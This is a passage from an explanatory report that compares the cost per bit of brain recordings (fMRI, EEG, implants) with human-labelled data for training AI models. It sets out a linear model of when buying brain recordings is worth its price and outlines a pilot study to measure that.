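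A fairer comparison counts only the information each source adds to the first rater's answer. In the earlier example, the decoder added 0.04 bits and a second, independent rater added 0.21. With one brain reading every four seconds and one human answer every ten, fMRI would add about 0.04 bits per dollar and the second rater about 5. If the raters all made the same mistakes, the second rater would add nothing, and fMRI would provide more added information per dollar despite its price.

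### Bits the experimenter already had

Transfer rates measure how well a message gets through, whether or not anyone already knew it. In Antonello and colleagues' experiment, the researchers chose the stories and used the full text of each one to score the decoder. For a developer, the 27 bits per dollar are therefore information about a podcast that anyone can download.

The same objection applies to decoding pictures, where the experimenter chose the image and so pays for information they already have. Spelling and speech are a little different because only the user knows the intended words in advance, but most people can type or say them. A decoder that conveys 13 bits per second may restore a paralysed person's ability to talk, and comparing its cost with a crowdworker's wage would make no sense. That benefit doesn't apply when collecting training data from people who can type.

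The transfer rate could overstate what a recording offers, but it could also understate it, because a decoder built to recover words misses whatever else the scan contains, such as whether the listener found the story convincing. Nobody can put a price per bit on such hidden reactions until someone has built and tested a decoder for them, and the figures for words and pictures are a poor substitute.

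Better decoders can also lower the price of each bit without new recordings. Antonello and colleagues raised the quality of their decoded text by 40–50% this way. They trained up to 50 versions of the decoder, each with a different story left out of its training data, and had every version decode the same scan. Then they searched for the text closest in meaning to all the results, which removed mistakes that only one or two versions had made. They also switched to a larger language model for predicting brain activity. This took roughly 4,000 hours on machines with three graphics processors each, plus 2,000 hours on ordinary machines. Even at a dollar per graphics-processor hour, the graphics-processor time alone would have cost $12,000, while 60 hours of scanning at Banville and colleagues' price would cost $56,000.

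### How little of the brain a good picture needs

In some impressive demonstrations of brain decoding, an image generator reconstructs a picture from a brain scan. The picture can look like the photograph the person saw even if the scan conveyed less than a whole photograph's worth of information.

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *BrainBits* by restricting how much of the recording could reach the generator. They added a bottleneck to existing reconstruction methods, a linear mapping that squeezes the scan into a short list of numbers, and the rest of the method had to work from that list. They trained the mapping for lists of different lengths to plot picture quality against the amount of brain signal available.

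One method, BrainDiffuser, normally uses about 14,000 voxels from the visual areas. With 50 numbers instead, it kept between 75% and 100% of its original score, depending on how the researchers measured similarity:

| Measure of similarity | Share of the original score kept with 50 numbers |
|---|---|
| DreamSim, a model of how alike people find two images | 75% |
| Pixel correlation | 89% |
| CLIP, which compares what the images depict | 95% |
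| SSIM, which compares local structure | 100% |

Many of the 50 numbers carried overlapping information, and about 16 independent directions accounted for 95% of their variation. The original scans had more than 2,000 such directions.

A rough conversion from directions to bits has to account for the noise in each direction. If signal and noise are both normally distributed, a direction conveys at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S is the variance of the signal and N here is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, sixteen directions convey at most 8 bits per picture. The volunteers saw a new picture every four seconds in a 7-tesla scanner, so this comes to 2 bits per second, or about 7 bits per dollar. Eight bits are enough to pick one picture out of 256 but far too few to specify a photograph, so the generator has to supply the remaining detail.

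The generator can do so because it has learned what photographs look like. Mayo and colleagues also ran the methods on random numbers in place of brain data, and the resulting pictures scored well above zero, so the percentages in the table overstate how much the brain data contributed. Newer generators can make better pictures while using no more of the scan, and a reader who judged by the pictures alone would wrongly credit the neuroscience for the improvement.

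Results were worse for language decoding. When researchers compressed whole-brain scans from about 90,000 numbers to 1,000, the decoder kept half of its original performance on one measure of meaning, but only 20–26% on two measures that compare wording. Even with the full scans, it scored not far above the random baseline. In one example, the speaker said two people both came from up north, were fairly new to a neighbourhood in Florida and had gone to "not great colleges". From the full scan, the decoder produced a passage about a shared university, a move to a different state and a degree in psychology. College and moving house are right, but the language model added the psychology degree, which the speaker had not mentioned.

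Developers can't save money by buying a smaller scan, because each of the 50 numbers is a weighted sum over thousands of voxels, and someone has to record them all to find the useful weights. BrainBits also doesn't prove that the rest of the scan has no useful information. As the researchers gave BrainDiffuser larger bottlenecks, it kept relying on the same patches of early visual cortex, so a method that drew on other regions might extract more. For now, a buyer pays for 14,000 voxels, and the reconstruction uses a tiny part of the information in them.

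### Hands against brain interfaces

Strasser (2026) argues in *Even Perfect Decoder-only BCIs will have less signal and precision than motor channels* that hands would outperform even a perfect decoder at tasks where a person has to point to something specific and commit to a choice. He labels the post speculative and offers arguments rather than experiments, but several of the arguments apply directly to collecting labels.

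The first is that a decoder could record answers the worker didn't mean to give. With a button, the computer records nothing until the worker presses it. A decoder that reads preferences would need some other way to tell a considered judgement from a passing idea, and if the worker had to enter a special mental state to submit each answer, much of the hoped-for speed would disappear.

It is also harder to tell what a brain recording refers to. A mouse click can tie a judgement to a particular sentence, but decoded disapproval might concern that sentence, the whole answer or something unrelated, such as an uncomfortable chair. Adding an eye tracker would help, but it is behavioural equipment and may provide much of the useful information on its own.

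Neural signals also drift from one session to the next, so users have to recalibrate a decoder, which they don't have to do with a keyboard. According to Live in the Future, the typing implant's accuracy declined after several days, and restoring it took 30 sentences of practice. That isn't much work, but it recurs for as long as the person uses the device.

Strasser guesses that reading someone's brain for half an hour would yield 100 to 1,000 useful bits about their tastes. By comparison, a rate of ten bits per second would yield 18,000 bits in that time. His guess works out to 0.2 to 2 bits per dollar at the price of 3-tesla fMRI, and 0.8 to 8 at the price of EEG. A worker who answers a yes/no question every ten seconds produces up to 180 bits in half an hour for $7.50, or up to 24 bits per dollar.

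He discounts the brain signal because most of it goes to redundancy, reference and correcting errors, but behaviour deserves a similar discount, which weakens his case. When someone types a review at several bits per second, most of those bits encode spelling and grammar, and only a few reveal what the person likes. The 2,400 bits per dollar at the top of the table are therefore as unrealistic for learning preferences as the 27 for fMRI. The gap between the two sources may well remain after both discounts, but nobody has measured it for the same target.

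Strasser accepts that a brain interface could provide continuous signals that hands don't, such as signs of attention, arousal or noticing an error. He doubts that they are worth much, because he thinks people's conscious choices account for 99% of what makes one person's output differ from another's. That percentage is an opinion, and people who want to use recordings to detect hidden motives and unspoken reactions would dispute it. In a companion post he calls read-only interfaces an "expensive hotkey system". That seems fair for giving commands, but it doesn't settle whether passive signals could improve an AI model.

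He proposes tests that would replace opinion with data. One is to leave a decoder switched on while people read or daydream, and count the commands it issues by mistake. Another is to have people select one of 20 objects on a cluttered screen using brain signals alone, brain signals with gaze, speech with gaze, and a mouse. A team could run both tests before paying for a large set of brain-decoded labels.

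### The price of the next hour

Hourly prices hide the difference between fixed and marginal cost. A fixed cost, such as a shielded room or the design of a study, stays the same however much data a team collects. If F is the total fixed cost, H the number of hours and c the marginal cost, then

average cost per hour = F/H + c

Crowdsourcing has a low fixed cost F, mostly for writing and testing the instructions, and a low marginal cost c. Both are high for fMRI. Mineault and colleagues attribute its high marginal cost to dedicated rooms, technicians and the refrigerant that cools the magnet, none of which gets much cheaper with practice. They therefore see conventional fMRI as a tool for proving that a method works, and favour implanted electrodes and functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow with sound waves, for collecting data on a large scale.

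Bits-per-dollar figures leave out the fixed cost of training the decoder. Antonello and colleagues used 20 hours of scans from each listener to train theirs. A team that does the same and then uses the decoder for one hour has paid for 21 hours and gets 1.3 bits per dollar, compared with the 27 in the table. Using it for 20 hours raises the figure to 13, and using it for 100 hours raises it to 22. Teams that train an AI model directly on the recordings avoid this cost, because every hour they record is training data.

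Almost all the cost of an implant is fixed. Suppose surgery, equipment and support came to $100,000, and the person used the device for 5,000 hours, or just under three hours a day for five years. That would average $20 an hour, which at 13.33 bits per second gives 2,400 bits per dollar, the same as the worker at the 10-bit ceiling. The $100,000 is invented, but the example shows that implants could compete on price if people used them for years. However, hardly anyone would accept brain surgery to label data, so developers would depend on patients who had implants for medical reasons, and on how those patients wanted to spend their time.

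Cheap EEG would lower the fixed cost and most of the marginal cost. If a headset cost $1,000 and lasted for 200 hours of work that the wearer was doing anyway, recording would add $5 an hour. At the laboratory's 1.31 bits per second, that would yield more than 900 bits per dollar. A cheap headset on a moving person probably wouldn't reach that rate, but even a tenth of it would be more bits per dollar than any recording in the earlier table except EEG with flickering targets. This is the most plausible route to affordable recordings, but response times and mouse movements from the same working day cost even less.

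### More hours or more people

Banville and colleagues compared brain-recording devices on accuracy, time and price. The noisiest, EEG, and the most precise, 7-tesla fMRI, cost nearly the same to reach a very low level of accuracy. The study measured accuracy by the correlation between a picture's true features and the features predicted from a single brain response. Reaching a correlation of 0.01, barely better than chance, took about 5,000 pictures with EEG and 57 with 7-tesla fMRI. But EEG experiments can show pictures much faster. At five pictures a second, the pace of one of the study's datasets, 5,000 pictures take 17 minutes and cost about $73. In the 7-tesla scanner, 57 pictures take four minutes and cost $69.

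At higher levels of accuracy, the stronger scanner pulls ahead. For a budget of $131,200, the fitted curves give these correlations:

| Device | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 7-tesla fMRI | 0.36 |
| MEG | 0.21 |
| EEG | 0.12–0.20 |
| 3-tesla fMRI | 0.12–0.17 |

Only the top row is based on a dataset of that size. The most expensive of the three EEG datasets cost an estimated $9,700, so the comparison assumes that the EEG curve still holds at more than thirteen times that spending. If it does, EEG gives about as much accuracy per dollar as the ordinary scanner that most researchers use.

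On these curves, each doubling of the data brings the same gain in accuracy, so each gain costs twice as much as the one before. With 7-tesla fMRI, going from 10 hours to 20 costs about $11,000, the next equal gain costs $22,000, and the one after that $44,000.

Those hours have to come from the same person. In the EEG dataset with the most volunteers, doubling their number from 24 to 48 raised the correlation by only 0.004, which could easily be chance. In two of the fMRI datasets, adding people made the decoder worse, probably because different people's brains respond differently to the same picture.

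Recording therefore can't expand the way crowdsourcing does. A button press means the same thing whoever presses it, so Hebart and colleagues could combine judgements from 12,340 workers who contributed about 380 each, and losing one worker would hardly matter. A team that wants 100 hours from one brain has to find someone willing to lie still in a scanner for that long, at a cost of $93,500, and has to start again if that person gives up. In the largest dataset that Banville and colleagues used, only four of the eight volunteers finished all 40 sessions.

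This result may not apply to training, because Banville and colleagues measured how well a decoder recovers pictures from the brains it was trained on, which AI developers seldom want for its own sake. What a language or vision model learns from one person's brain may be useful more widely. Vattikonda and colleagues found, for instance, that a speech model tuned on one listener got better at predicting the other two. Recording a few people for a long time might then be enough, but their reactions would be a poor basis for learning what the public values.

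### Sharing the bill

Recordings become much cheaper per team when many teams use them. The eight public datasets that Banville and colleagues reused cost an estimated $1,500 to $131,200 each, or about $281,000 in total. This estimate is too low because it counts only the time spent showing the training pictures. For the largest dataset, it covers 120 hours of the 160 recorded. At the same hourly prices, all 498 hours in the eight datasets would cost about $381,000. Downloading the collection costs a team almost nothing, and if 100 teams use it, the recording cost is less than $4,000 per team.

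However, the 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements are also free to download, so reuse lowers the price of behavioural data as well as recordings and doesn't by itself favour recordings.

A team that uses shared recordings also can't ask the volunteers new questions, such as whether they trusted a speaker, or show them the outputs of a new chatbot. When a whole field depends on a few datasets, its methods may start to fit the peculiarities of those datasets. Mayo and colleagues warn that researchers can easily tune their methods to the pictures and text in standard collections by accident, and mistake the result for better decoding.

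Consent adds a cost that hourly prices leave out. The three listeners in Antonello and colleagues' study gave written consent under a procedure that an ethics board had approved. Preparing such a procedure is mostly a fixed cost, and obtaining consent from three people takes little time compared with 60 hours of scanning. Later expenses may be larger. If the original form mentioned only research on the brain, a company that wants to train a commercial product may need to ask the volunteers again, and it may have to remove the data of anyone who withdraws. Where the law treats neural data as especially sensitive, secure storage and limits on sharing add further costs. Limits on sharing matter most because existing recordings are affordable when many users share their cost.

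The limits of today's decoders give volunteers some privacy. Banville and colleagues point out that decoders work well only for things an experimenter shows to a person, and that decoding imagination or silent reasoning gives mediocre results even with a cooperative volunteer. They conclude that nobody can currently use a scanner to read a person's passing thoughts without consent. But the recordings most worth paying for would be those that reveal motives and reactions people don't express, which people also have most reason to protect. If decoders improve enough to make such data valuable, volunteers will probably ask for more money and stricter conditions.

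## When should a fixed budget include brain recordings?

Bits per dollar can rank sources that carry the same kind of information, but a developer pays for a model that makes fewer mistakes, and the number of mistakes a bit prevents varies. In the earlier example of a rater and a decoder, one decoder reading added 0.04 bits and never changed the best guess. A label's effect also depends on how many labels the model already has. For a simple model with 4,096 weights to learn, adding 10,000 labels reduces the error more than 90 times as much after the first 100,000 labels as after the first million, although both batches count equally in a transfer rate.

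A more useful measure of a recording is the number of extra labels that would reduce the model's error by the same amount. Labels have a price, so this number can be converted into dollars. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* derives this number of labels mathematically for a simplified learner and works out when a team with a fixed budget should buy recordings.

### A linear model of brains and tasks

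Suppose an AI model has to predict a score for each picture, such as how dangerous a road scene looks. The paper represents a picture as a list of d_x numbers, x, and its score as a weighted sum of them plus noise:

score = β · x + label noise

The list β contains the correct weights, which the model has to learn. The label noise has variance σ_y² and averages out to zero.

When someone looks at the picture, their brain also computes d_ℓ weighted sums of x, far fewer than the d_x numbers in the picture. Each of these brain features varies randomly from one viewing to the next, and the recording adds measurement noise.

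The task may depend partly on information that the brain features lack. The task-brain mismatch, m, is the length of the part of β that no combination of brain features can express. If β has length 1, then m² is the share of the predictable variation in scores that the brain features do not capture.

The learner works in two stages:

1. It fits a linear encoding model to n_B brain samples, each of which is a picture with the recorded response to it. The encoding model has to predict the recordings using only d_ℓ features of the picture, so it finds the features to which the recorded activity responds.
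2. It fits the task weights to n_T labelled pictures, with a penalty on any part of the weights that lies outside those features.

If b is the model's estimate of β, the second stage minimises

average squared error on the labels + λ × (length of the part of b outside the brain features)²

The penalty makes the model rely less on anything in the picture that the recorded brain activity does not reflect. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary regression on the labels. The finished model takes only the picture as input, so using it requires no brain recordings.

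### The exchange rate

The exchange rate, ρ, is the number of extra labels that lowers the error as much as one brain sample does:

error(n_B, n_T) = error(0, n_T + ρ n_B)

If 1,000 brain samples help as much as 5,000 extra labels, ρ is 5. For a team that already has many labels and chooses the best λ, the researchers show that

ρ = [(d_x − d_ℓ) / d_x] × σ_y² / [δ + n_B m² / (d_x − d_ℓ)]

Label noise, σ_y², raises the exchange rate. A noisier label gives the model less information, so a brain sample can replace more labels.

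The quantity δ measures how hard it is to learn the brain features that matter for the task. In the simplest case, where each feature appears in k recording channels and the mismatch is small, δ is roughly

measurement noise / k + neural variability

Recording more channels averages out measurement noise, but only more brain samples can remove the variability of the brain itself.

The number of brain dimensions, d_ℓ, determines how much of the picture the model can discard. Suppose the picture has 4,096 numbers and the brain uses 410 features. If we knew those features exactly and they contained everything the task needs, the model would have to learn 410 weights instead of 4,096 and would need about a tenth as many labels.

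The mismatch m has little effect on the first few brain samples, but it makes the exchange rate fall as recordings accumulate. The total value of n_B brain samples, in labels, is

value = V × n_B / (n_B + h)

where V = σ_y² (d_x − d_ℓ)² / (d_x m²) and h = δ (d_x − d_ℓ) / m². V is the value of unlimited recordings, and h is the number of brain samples that provides half of it. The value levels off because, once the learner knows the brain features precisely, further recordings can't tell it about the part of the task that those features leave out.

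The table gives V for 4,096 picture numbers and 410 brain features, with σ_y² = 1. It assumes that labelling costs $15 an hour and produces one label every two seconds.

| Mismatch (m) | Predictable variation missed by the brain features | Value of unlimited recordings | Price of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 1.3 million labels | $11,000 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 330,000 labels | $2,800 |
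| 0.3 | 9% | 37,000 labels | $310 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13,000 labels | $110 |
| 1 | 100% | 3,300 labels | $28 |

The value depends strongly on m. Unlimited recordings of brain features that captured 75% of what the task needs, a share that would seem impressive in most experiments, would be worth only $110 of labels. All these values grow in proportion to label noise.

In the bottom row, recordings with no connection to the task still have some value because the penalty acts as a regulariser even when it falls on poorly chosen weights. By the same formula, ordinary ridge regression, which penalises all the weights equally and needs no recordings, is worth about 4,100 labels. The paper compares recordings with a label-only model that has no penalty. In a stricter comparison, where that model had a ridge penalty, the recordings would do better only if m was below about 0.9.

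Since V is a fixed number of labels, the percentage saved shrinks as the team collects more labels. If V is 1.3 million, unlimited recordings save about 12% of the labels for a team that has 10 million and about 1% for a team that has 100 million.

### Value from what the brain ignores

To find where in the picture this improvement comes from, the researchers also separated the directions in x that affect the recorded brain activity from those that don't, and calculated the value of recordings for test pictures that varied only in one group or the other. With large amounts of both kinds of data, recordings had no value in the directions that affect the brain activity and were worth slightly more than V in the directions that don't.

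In the road-scene example, recordings might show that a viewer's brain responds to the distance of the next car but not to the shade of the sky. The model that predicts danger still has to learn from labels how much distance matters, because the encoding model was not trained on danger scores. But it no longer has to learn a weight for the shade of the sky. With limited labels, it would otherwise give the sky some weight by chance, and its predictions would change with the sky's shade.

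In the paper's model, recordings usually help more when the test pictures vary more in the directions that the brain ignores. This could explain why recordings have sometimes made models more robust without making them much more accurate. It also fits the earlier finding that models trained to resemble a mouse's brain make less use of fine detail.

### When recordings make a model worse

The same penalty can do harm if the brain ignores something that the task needs. For example, if viewers' brains barely register the faint sheen of ice on a road, the penalty makes the model give the sheen too little weight. This does little harm if the sheen varies no more than other features of the pictures, but it may vary a great deal in winter pictures.

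The researchers found that, with plenty of recordings, the value becomes negative when the test pictures vary more than twice as much in the missing direction as they do, on average, across all the directions that the brain ignores. In their calculation, they choose λ for test pictures that vary equally in every direction. A team that could tune λ on some labelled winter pictures would avoid most of the harm, since it could reduce λ to zero.

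Keeping λ fixed while collecting more labels causes a similar problem. The best λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n_T, because the brain data is less useful when there are plenty of labels. If λ stays at 1, the error never falls below m²/4, however many labels the team adds. If m = 0.05, σ_y² = 1 and the brain features are known perfectly, a label-only model would become more accurate than this one at about 4.4 million labels.

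A very poor match between brain and task makes δ negative when the brain features capture less of the task than randomly chosen features would. More recordings then reduce the value, because they identify the unhelpful features more precisely.

### How much to buy

Let c_B be the price of one brain sample and c_T the price of one label. A team that spends part of its budget on n_B brain samples has less left for labels, but the recordings make up for some of the labels it didn't buy. Its effective number of labels is

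(budget − c_B n_B) / c_T + value of n_B brain samples

One more brain sample raises this total only if it is worth more than c_B / c_T labels. Brain samples are worth most at the beginning, when each replaces about [(d_x − d_ℓ) / d_x] × σ_y² / δ labels. If even these aren't worth their price, no later ones will be. So the team should buy recordings only if

F = (c_T / c_B) × [(d_x − d_ℓ) / d_x] × (σ_y² / δ)

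is greater than 1, and δ is positive. If F is greater than 1, the team should keep buying until the next brain sample is worth exactly what it costs. Setting the slope of the value curve equal to c_B / c_T gives

best n_B = δ (d_x − d_ℓ) (√F − 1) / m²

which is the same as h × (√F − 1). The main text of *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* prints the factor in brackets as √F − δ and leaves out the δ in front, but the proof in its appendix leads to the version given here. The two agree only when δ is 1.

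After paying for the recordings, the team gains the equivalent of

c_T × V × (1 − 1/√F)²

in extra budget. At F = 4 this is a quarter of the full value of unlimited recordings.

Once the budget is large, the best number of brain samples, n_B, doesn't grow with it. If a team's budget is already large and grows tenfold, the team should therefore buy about the same number of brain samples and spend the rest on labels.

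F barely depends on m, which affects it only through δ, so F > 1 is a weak reason to start a study. When m is large, F can exceed 1 even though recordings yield a gain of only a few dollars, because V is tiny. The gain also has to exceed the fixed costs, which the rule leaves out.

### The fMRI case

The researchers apply their formulas to a simplified fMRI experiment. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers, and 10,000 voxels respond to 410 brain features. In a single response, 40% of a voxel's variation comes from the picture, 40% from measurement noise and 20% from neural variability. The scanner records a response every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour.

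At $935 an hour for the scanner, one brain sample costs 52 cents. A worker on $15 an hour who also produces 1,800 labels an hour charges 0.83 cents for each. The cost ratio c_B / c_T is therefore about 62, and F exceeds 1 only if

σ_y² / δ > 62 / 0.9 ≈ 69

In the paper's example, where m is 0.05, the best budget already excludes recordings at a cost ratio of 20. The rule for large budgets then implies that σ_y² / δ is at most about 22, less than a third of what these prices require. Recordings would break even only if the scanner cost no more than $300 an hour.

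This example also assumes very noisy labels. The researchers set the labels' signal-to-noise ratio at a tenth of the recordings', which gives σ_y² = 15 when β has length 1. Noise then accounts for 15 times as much of the variation in labels as the pictures do. The next table uses this value, with δ set to 0.675 so that the break-even cost ratio is 20.

| Hours of scanning | Labels replaced per brain sample | Price of the scanning | Price of the labels replaced |
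|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.6 | $9,350 | $2,900 |
| 100 | 16.9 | $93,500 | $25,400 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | $935,000 | $107,000 |
| Unlimited | Falls towards 0 | Unlimited | $166,000 |

During the first ten hours of scanning, each brain sample is worth almost 20 labels but costs as much as 62. Those hours therefore provide about a third of the benefit that the same money would buy in labels, and later hours provide less.

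A better scanner wouldn't change this conclusion, because most of the measurement noise already averages out when 10,000 voxels record only 410 features. Neural variability alone keeps δ at about 0.5. Even a scanner with no measurement noise would raise σ_y² / δ only to 30 and the break-even price to about $400 an hour.

A cheaper but equally informative recording method could change this result. At $75 an hour, the cost ratio would be 5 and F would be 4. The team should then buy about 550 hours for $41,000, which would replace $83,000 of labels. EEG, at $263 an hour and five pictures a second, would have a cost ratio below 2, but its much noisier responses would also raise δ.

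The assumed rate of 1,800 brain samples an hour favours scanning. The THINGS-data scans allowed at most 800 an hour, which raises the cost ratio to 140. *Dataset Bridges Human Vision and Machine Learning* (Spice, 2019) describes a dataset for which four volunteers each viewed 5,000 images over 20 or more hours of scanning. That is at most 250 images an hour, or a cost ratio of about 450. Slower experiments may get a cleaner response to each image, which would lower δ, but δ would have to fall by a factor of seven to offset the drop from 1,800 to 250 images an hour.

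### Expensive labels

The answer changes when labels cost more. The next table keeps the price of a brain sample at 52 cents and varies the price of a label.

| Source of the label | Price of a label | Cost ratio | σ_y² / δ has to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model | 0.1 cents | 520 | 580 |
| A worker taking two seconds | 0.83 cents | 62 | 69 |
| A worker taking ten seconds | 4.2 cents | 12 | 14 |
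| A worker taking two minutes | 50 cents | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| A doctor taking one minute | $2.50 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

If σ_y² / δ is 22, as in the paper's example, recordings become worth buying once a label costs more than about 2.6 cents, as many ordinary judgements do. But a worker who spends ten seconds on a picture probably makes fewer random errors than one who spends two, so σ_y² should fall as the price of a label rises.

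Suppose a developer wants to use doctors' opinions to train a model to judge medical images. The people in the scanner should probably be doctors too, since their brains are more likely to respond to the relevant features. Paying them $150 an hour raises the price of scanning to $1,085 an hour. If σ_y² is 1 and δ is 0.5, F is about 7.5. With m at 0.05, the best plan includes about 710 hours of scanning for $770,000, which replaces $2.1 million of labels.

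With m at 0.5, however, the optimum under the same formulas is only seven hours of scanning, for a gain of about $13,000. Designing the study could easily cost more than that. For expensive labels, the decision therefore depends mainly on how much of the task the recorded brain features capture, which nobody knows for medical images before trying it.

These calculations also assume that the developer is buying a large number of labels. A team with only 1,000 doctors' labels can't gain $2 million from recordings. Even if it knew all 410 brain features exactly and the task needed nothing else, its labels would be as useful as about 10,000 labels without that knowledge. The recordings would save it 9,000 labels, or $22,500, which would pay for about 20 hours of scanning. Recordings bring the largest percentage savings when labels are scarce, but the dollar savings may be too small to pay for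 them.

When someone else has already paid for the recordings, c_B is close to zero and F is very large, so a team should use all the available recordings as long as it chooses λ carefully.

### What the calculation leaves out

The researchers chose a linear model because they could solve it, and they say that real brains and tasks are nonlinear. They tested the formulas on simulated data from a much smaller system, with 8 picture numbers, 5 brain features and 8 recording channels, and the simulations matched the theory closely. Simulation was impractical at the scale of the fMRI example, so those results come from the formulas alone. Nobody has yet measured the exchange rate for a real brain and a real task.

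The settings also favour recordings, as the researchers acknowledge. A mismatch of 0.05 means the brain features contain 99.75% of what the task needs. The learner is also given the correct number of brain features, which a real team would have to estimate. If recordings aren't worth their ordinary price under these conditions, they are unlikely to be worth it under less favourable ones, unless nonlinear models use recordings much more efficiently.

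Most developers also start from a pretrained model instead of learning 4,096 weights from scratch. Pretraining has already taught the model to ignore much irrelevant detail, so it has less of this to learn from brain recordings. This may be why brain-tuning helped larger speech models less. The paper's model isn't pretrained, so it can't be used to estimate how much pretraining would lower the exchange rate.

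A more basic limit is the assumption that label noise averages out to zero. Under that assumption, a model with enough labels always reaches the right answer, so recordings can only save money. But people sometimes all make the same mistake, or all conceal the same motive. A model trained only on their labels then learns the wrong answer, and its error levels off above the minimum. Recordings that brought the error below that plateau would have no finite exchange rate with labels, because no number of extra labels could do the same.

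The two-stage learner wouldn't necessarily achieve this. It still fits its weights to the labels, and the recordings only determine which parts of the picture it penalises. If raters overestimate the danger of red cars, their brains presumably respond to the colour red, so the penalty wouldn't correct that mistake. Correcting it would require a decoder trained on something more reliable than the raters' answers, such as accident records. F therefore applies to targets that people can label correctly on average. For targets that behaviour can't reveal, a team has to compare the recordings with other sources of the truth, including on price.

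### A pilot study

A team could estimate the exchange rate on real data without measuring δ, σ_y² or m. The value curve has only two unknown numbers, V and h, and a modest experiment can estimate both. It would ideally begin with public recordings, so that the only new expense is labels and computing:

1. Choose a task with a reliable test set, such as pictures whose correct answers come from later outcomes or a panel of experts. Include some test pictures from unfamiliar conditions, since recordings may help or harm more there.
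2. Train the model on labels alone, using 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to perhaps 64,000. Tune an ordinary penalty for each model, so that the recordings don't get credit for something ridge regression could do. Plot the error against the number of labels.
3. Train the model again with two, four, eight and sixteen hours of recordings added to several of these label sets. Choose λ on separate validation pictures, and allow it to be zero.
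4. For each model trained with recordings, find the number of labels at which a label-only model has the same error. The difference between that number and the labels actually used is the value of the recordings.
5. Fit V × n_B / (n_B + h) to these values, and calculate F as (c_T / c_B) × V / h. If F is above 1, the curve recommends buying h × (√F − 1) brain samples.

The team should repeat the third step with shuffled recordings, and again with the response times of the people who gave the labels. If response times give the same gain as the recordings, the recordings aren't worth their price, whatever F is. The team should also use recordings from several people, because one unusually attentive volunteer could give a misleading result.

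Suppose a label-only model gets 20% of test pictures wrong with 10,000 labels and 19% wrong with 14,000. A model trained on 10,000 labels and two hours of recordings (3,600 brain samples) gets 19.5% wrong. The label-only model would need about 12,000 labels to match that, so the recordings are worth about 2,000 labels, an exchange rate of 0.56 labels per brain sample.

At a cost ratio of 62, those two hours would have to be worth about 220,000 labels to break even. No plausible measurement error could account for a gap that large, so even a rough pilot could settle the question for cheap labels. For the doctors' labels, the break-even point is only about 870. If the error rates were uncertain by a quarter of a percentage point, the estimate of 2,000 could be off by about 1,000. The team would then need more training runs and a larger test set before booking the scanner.
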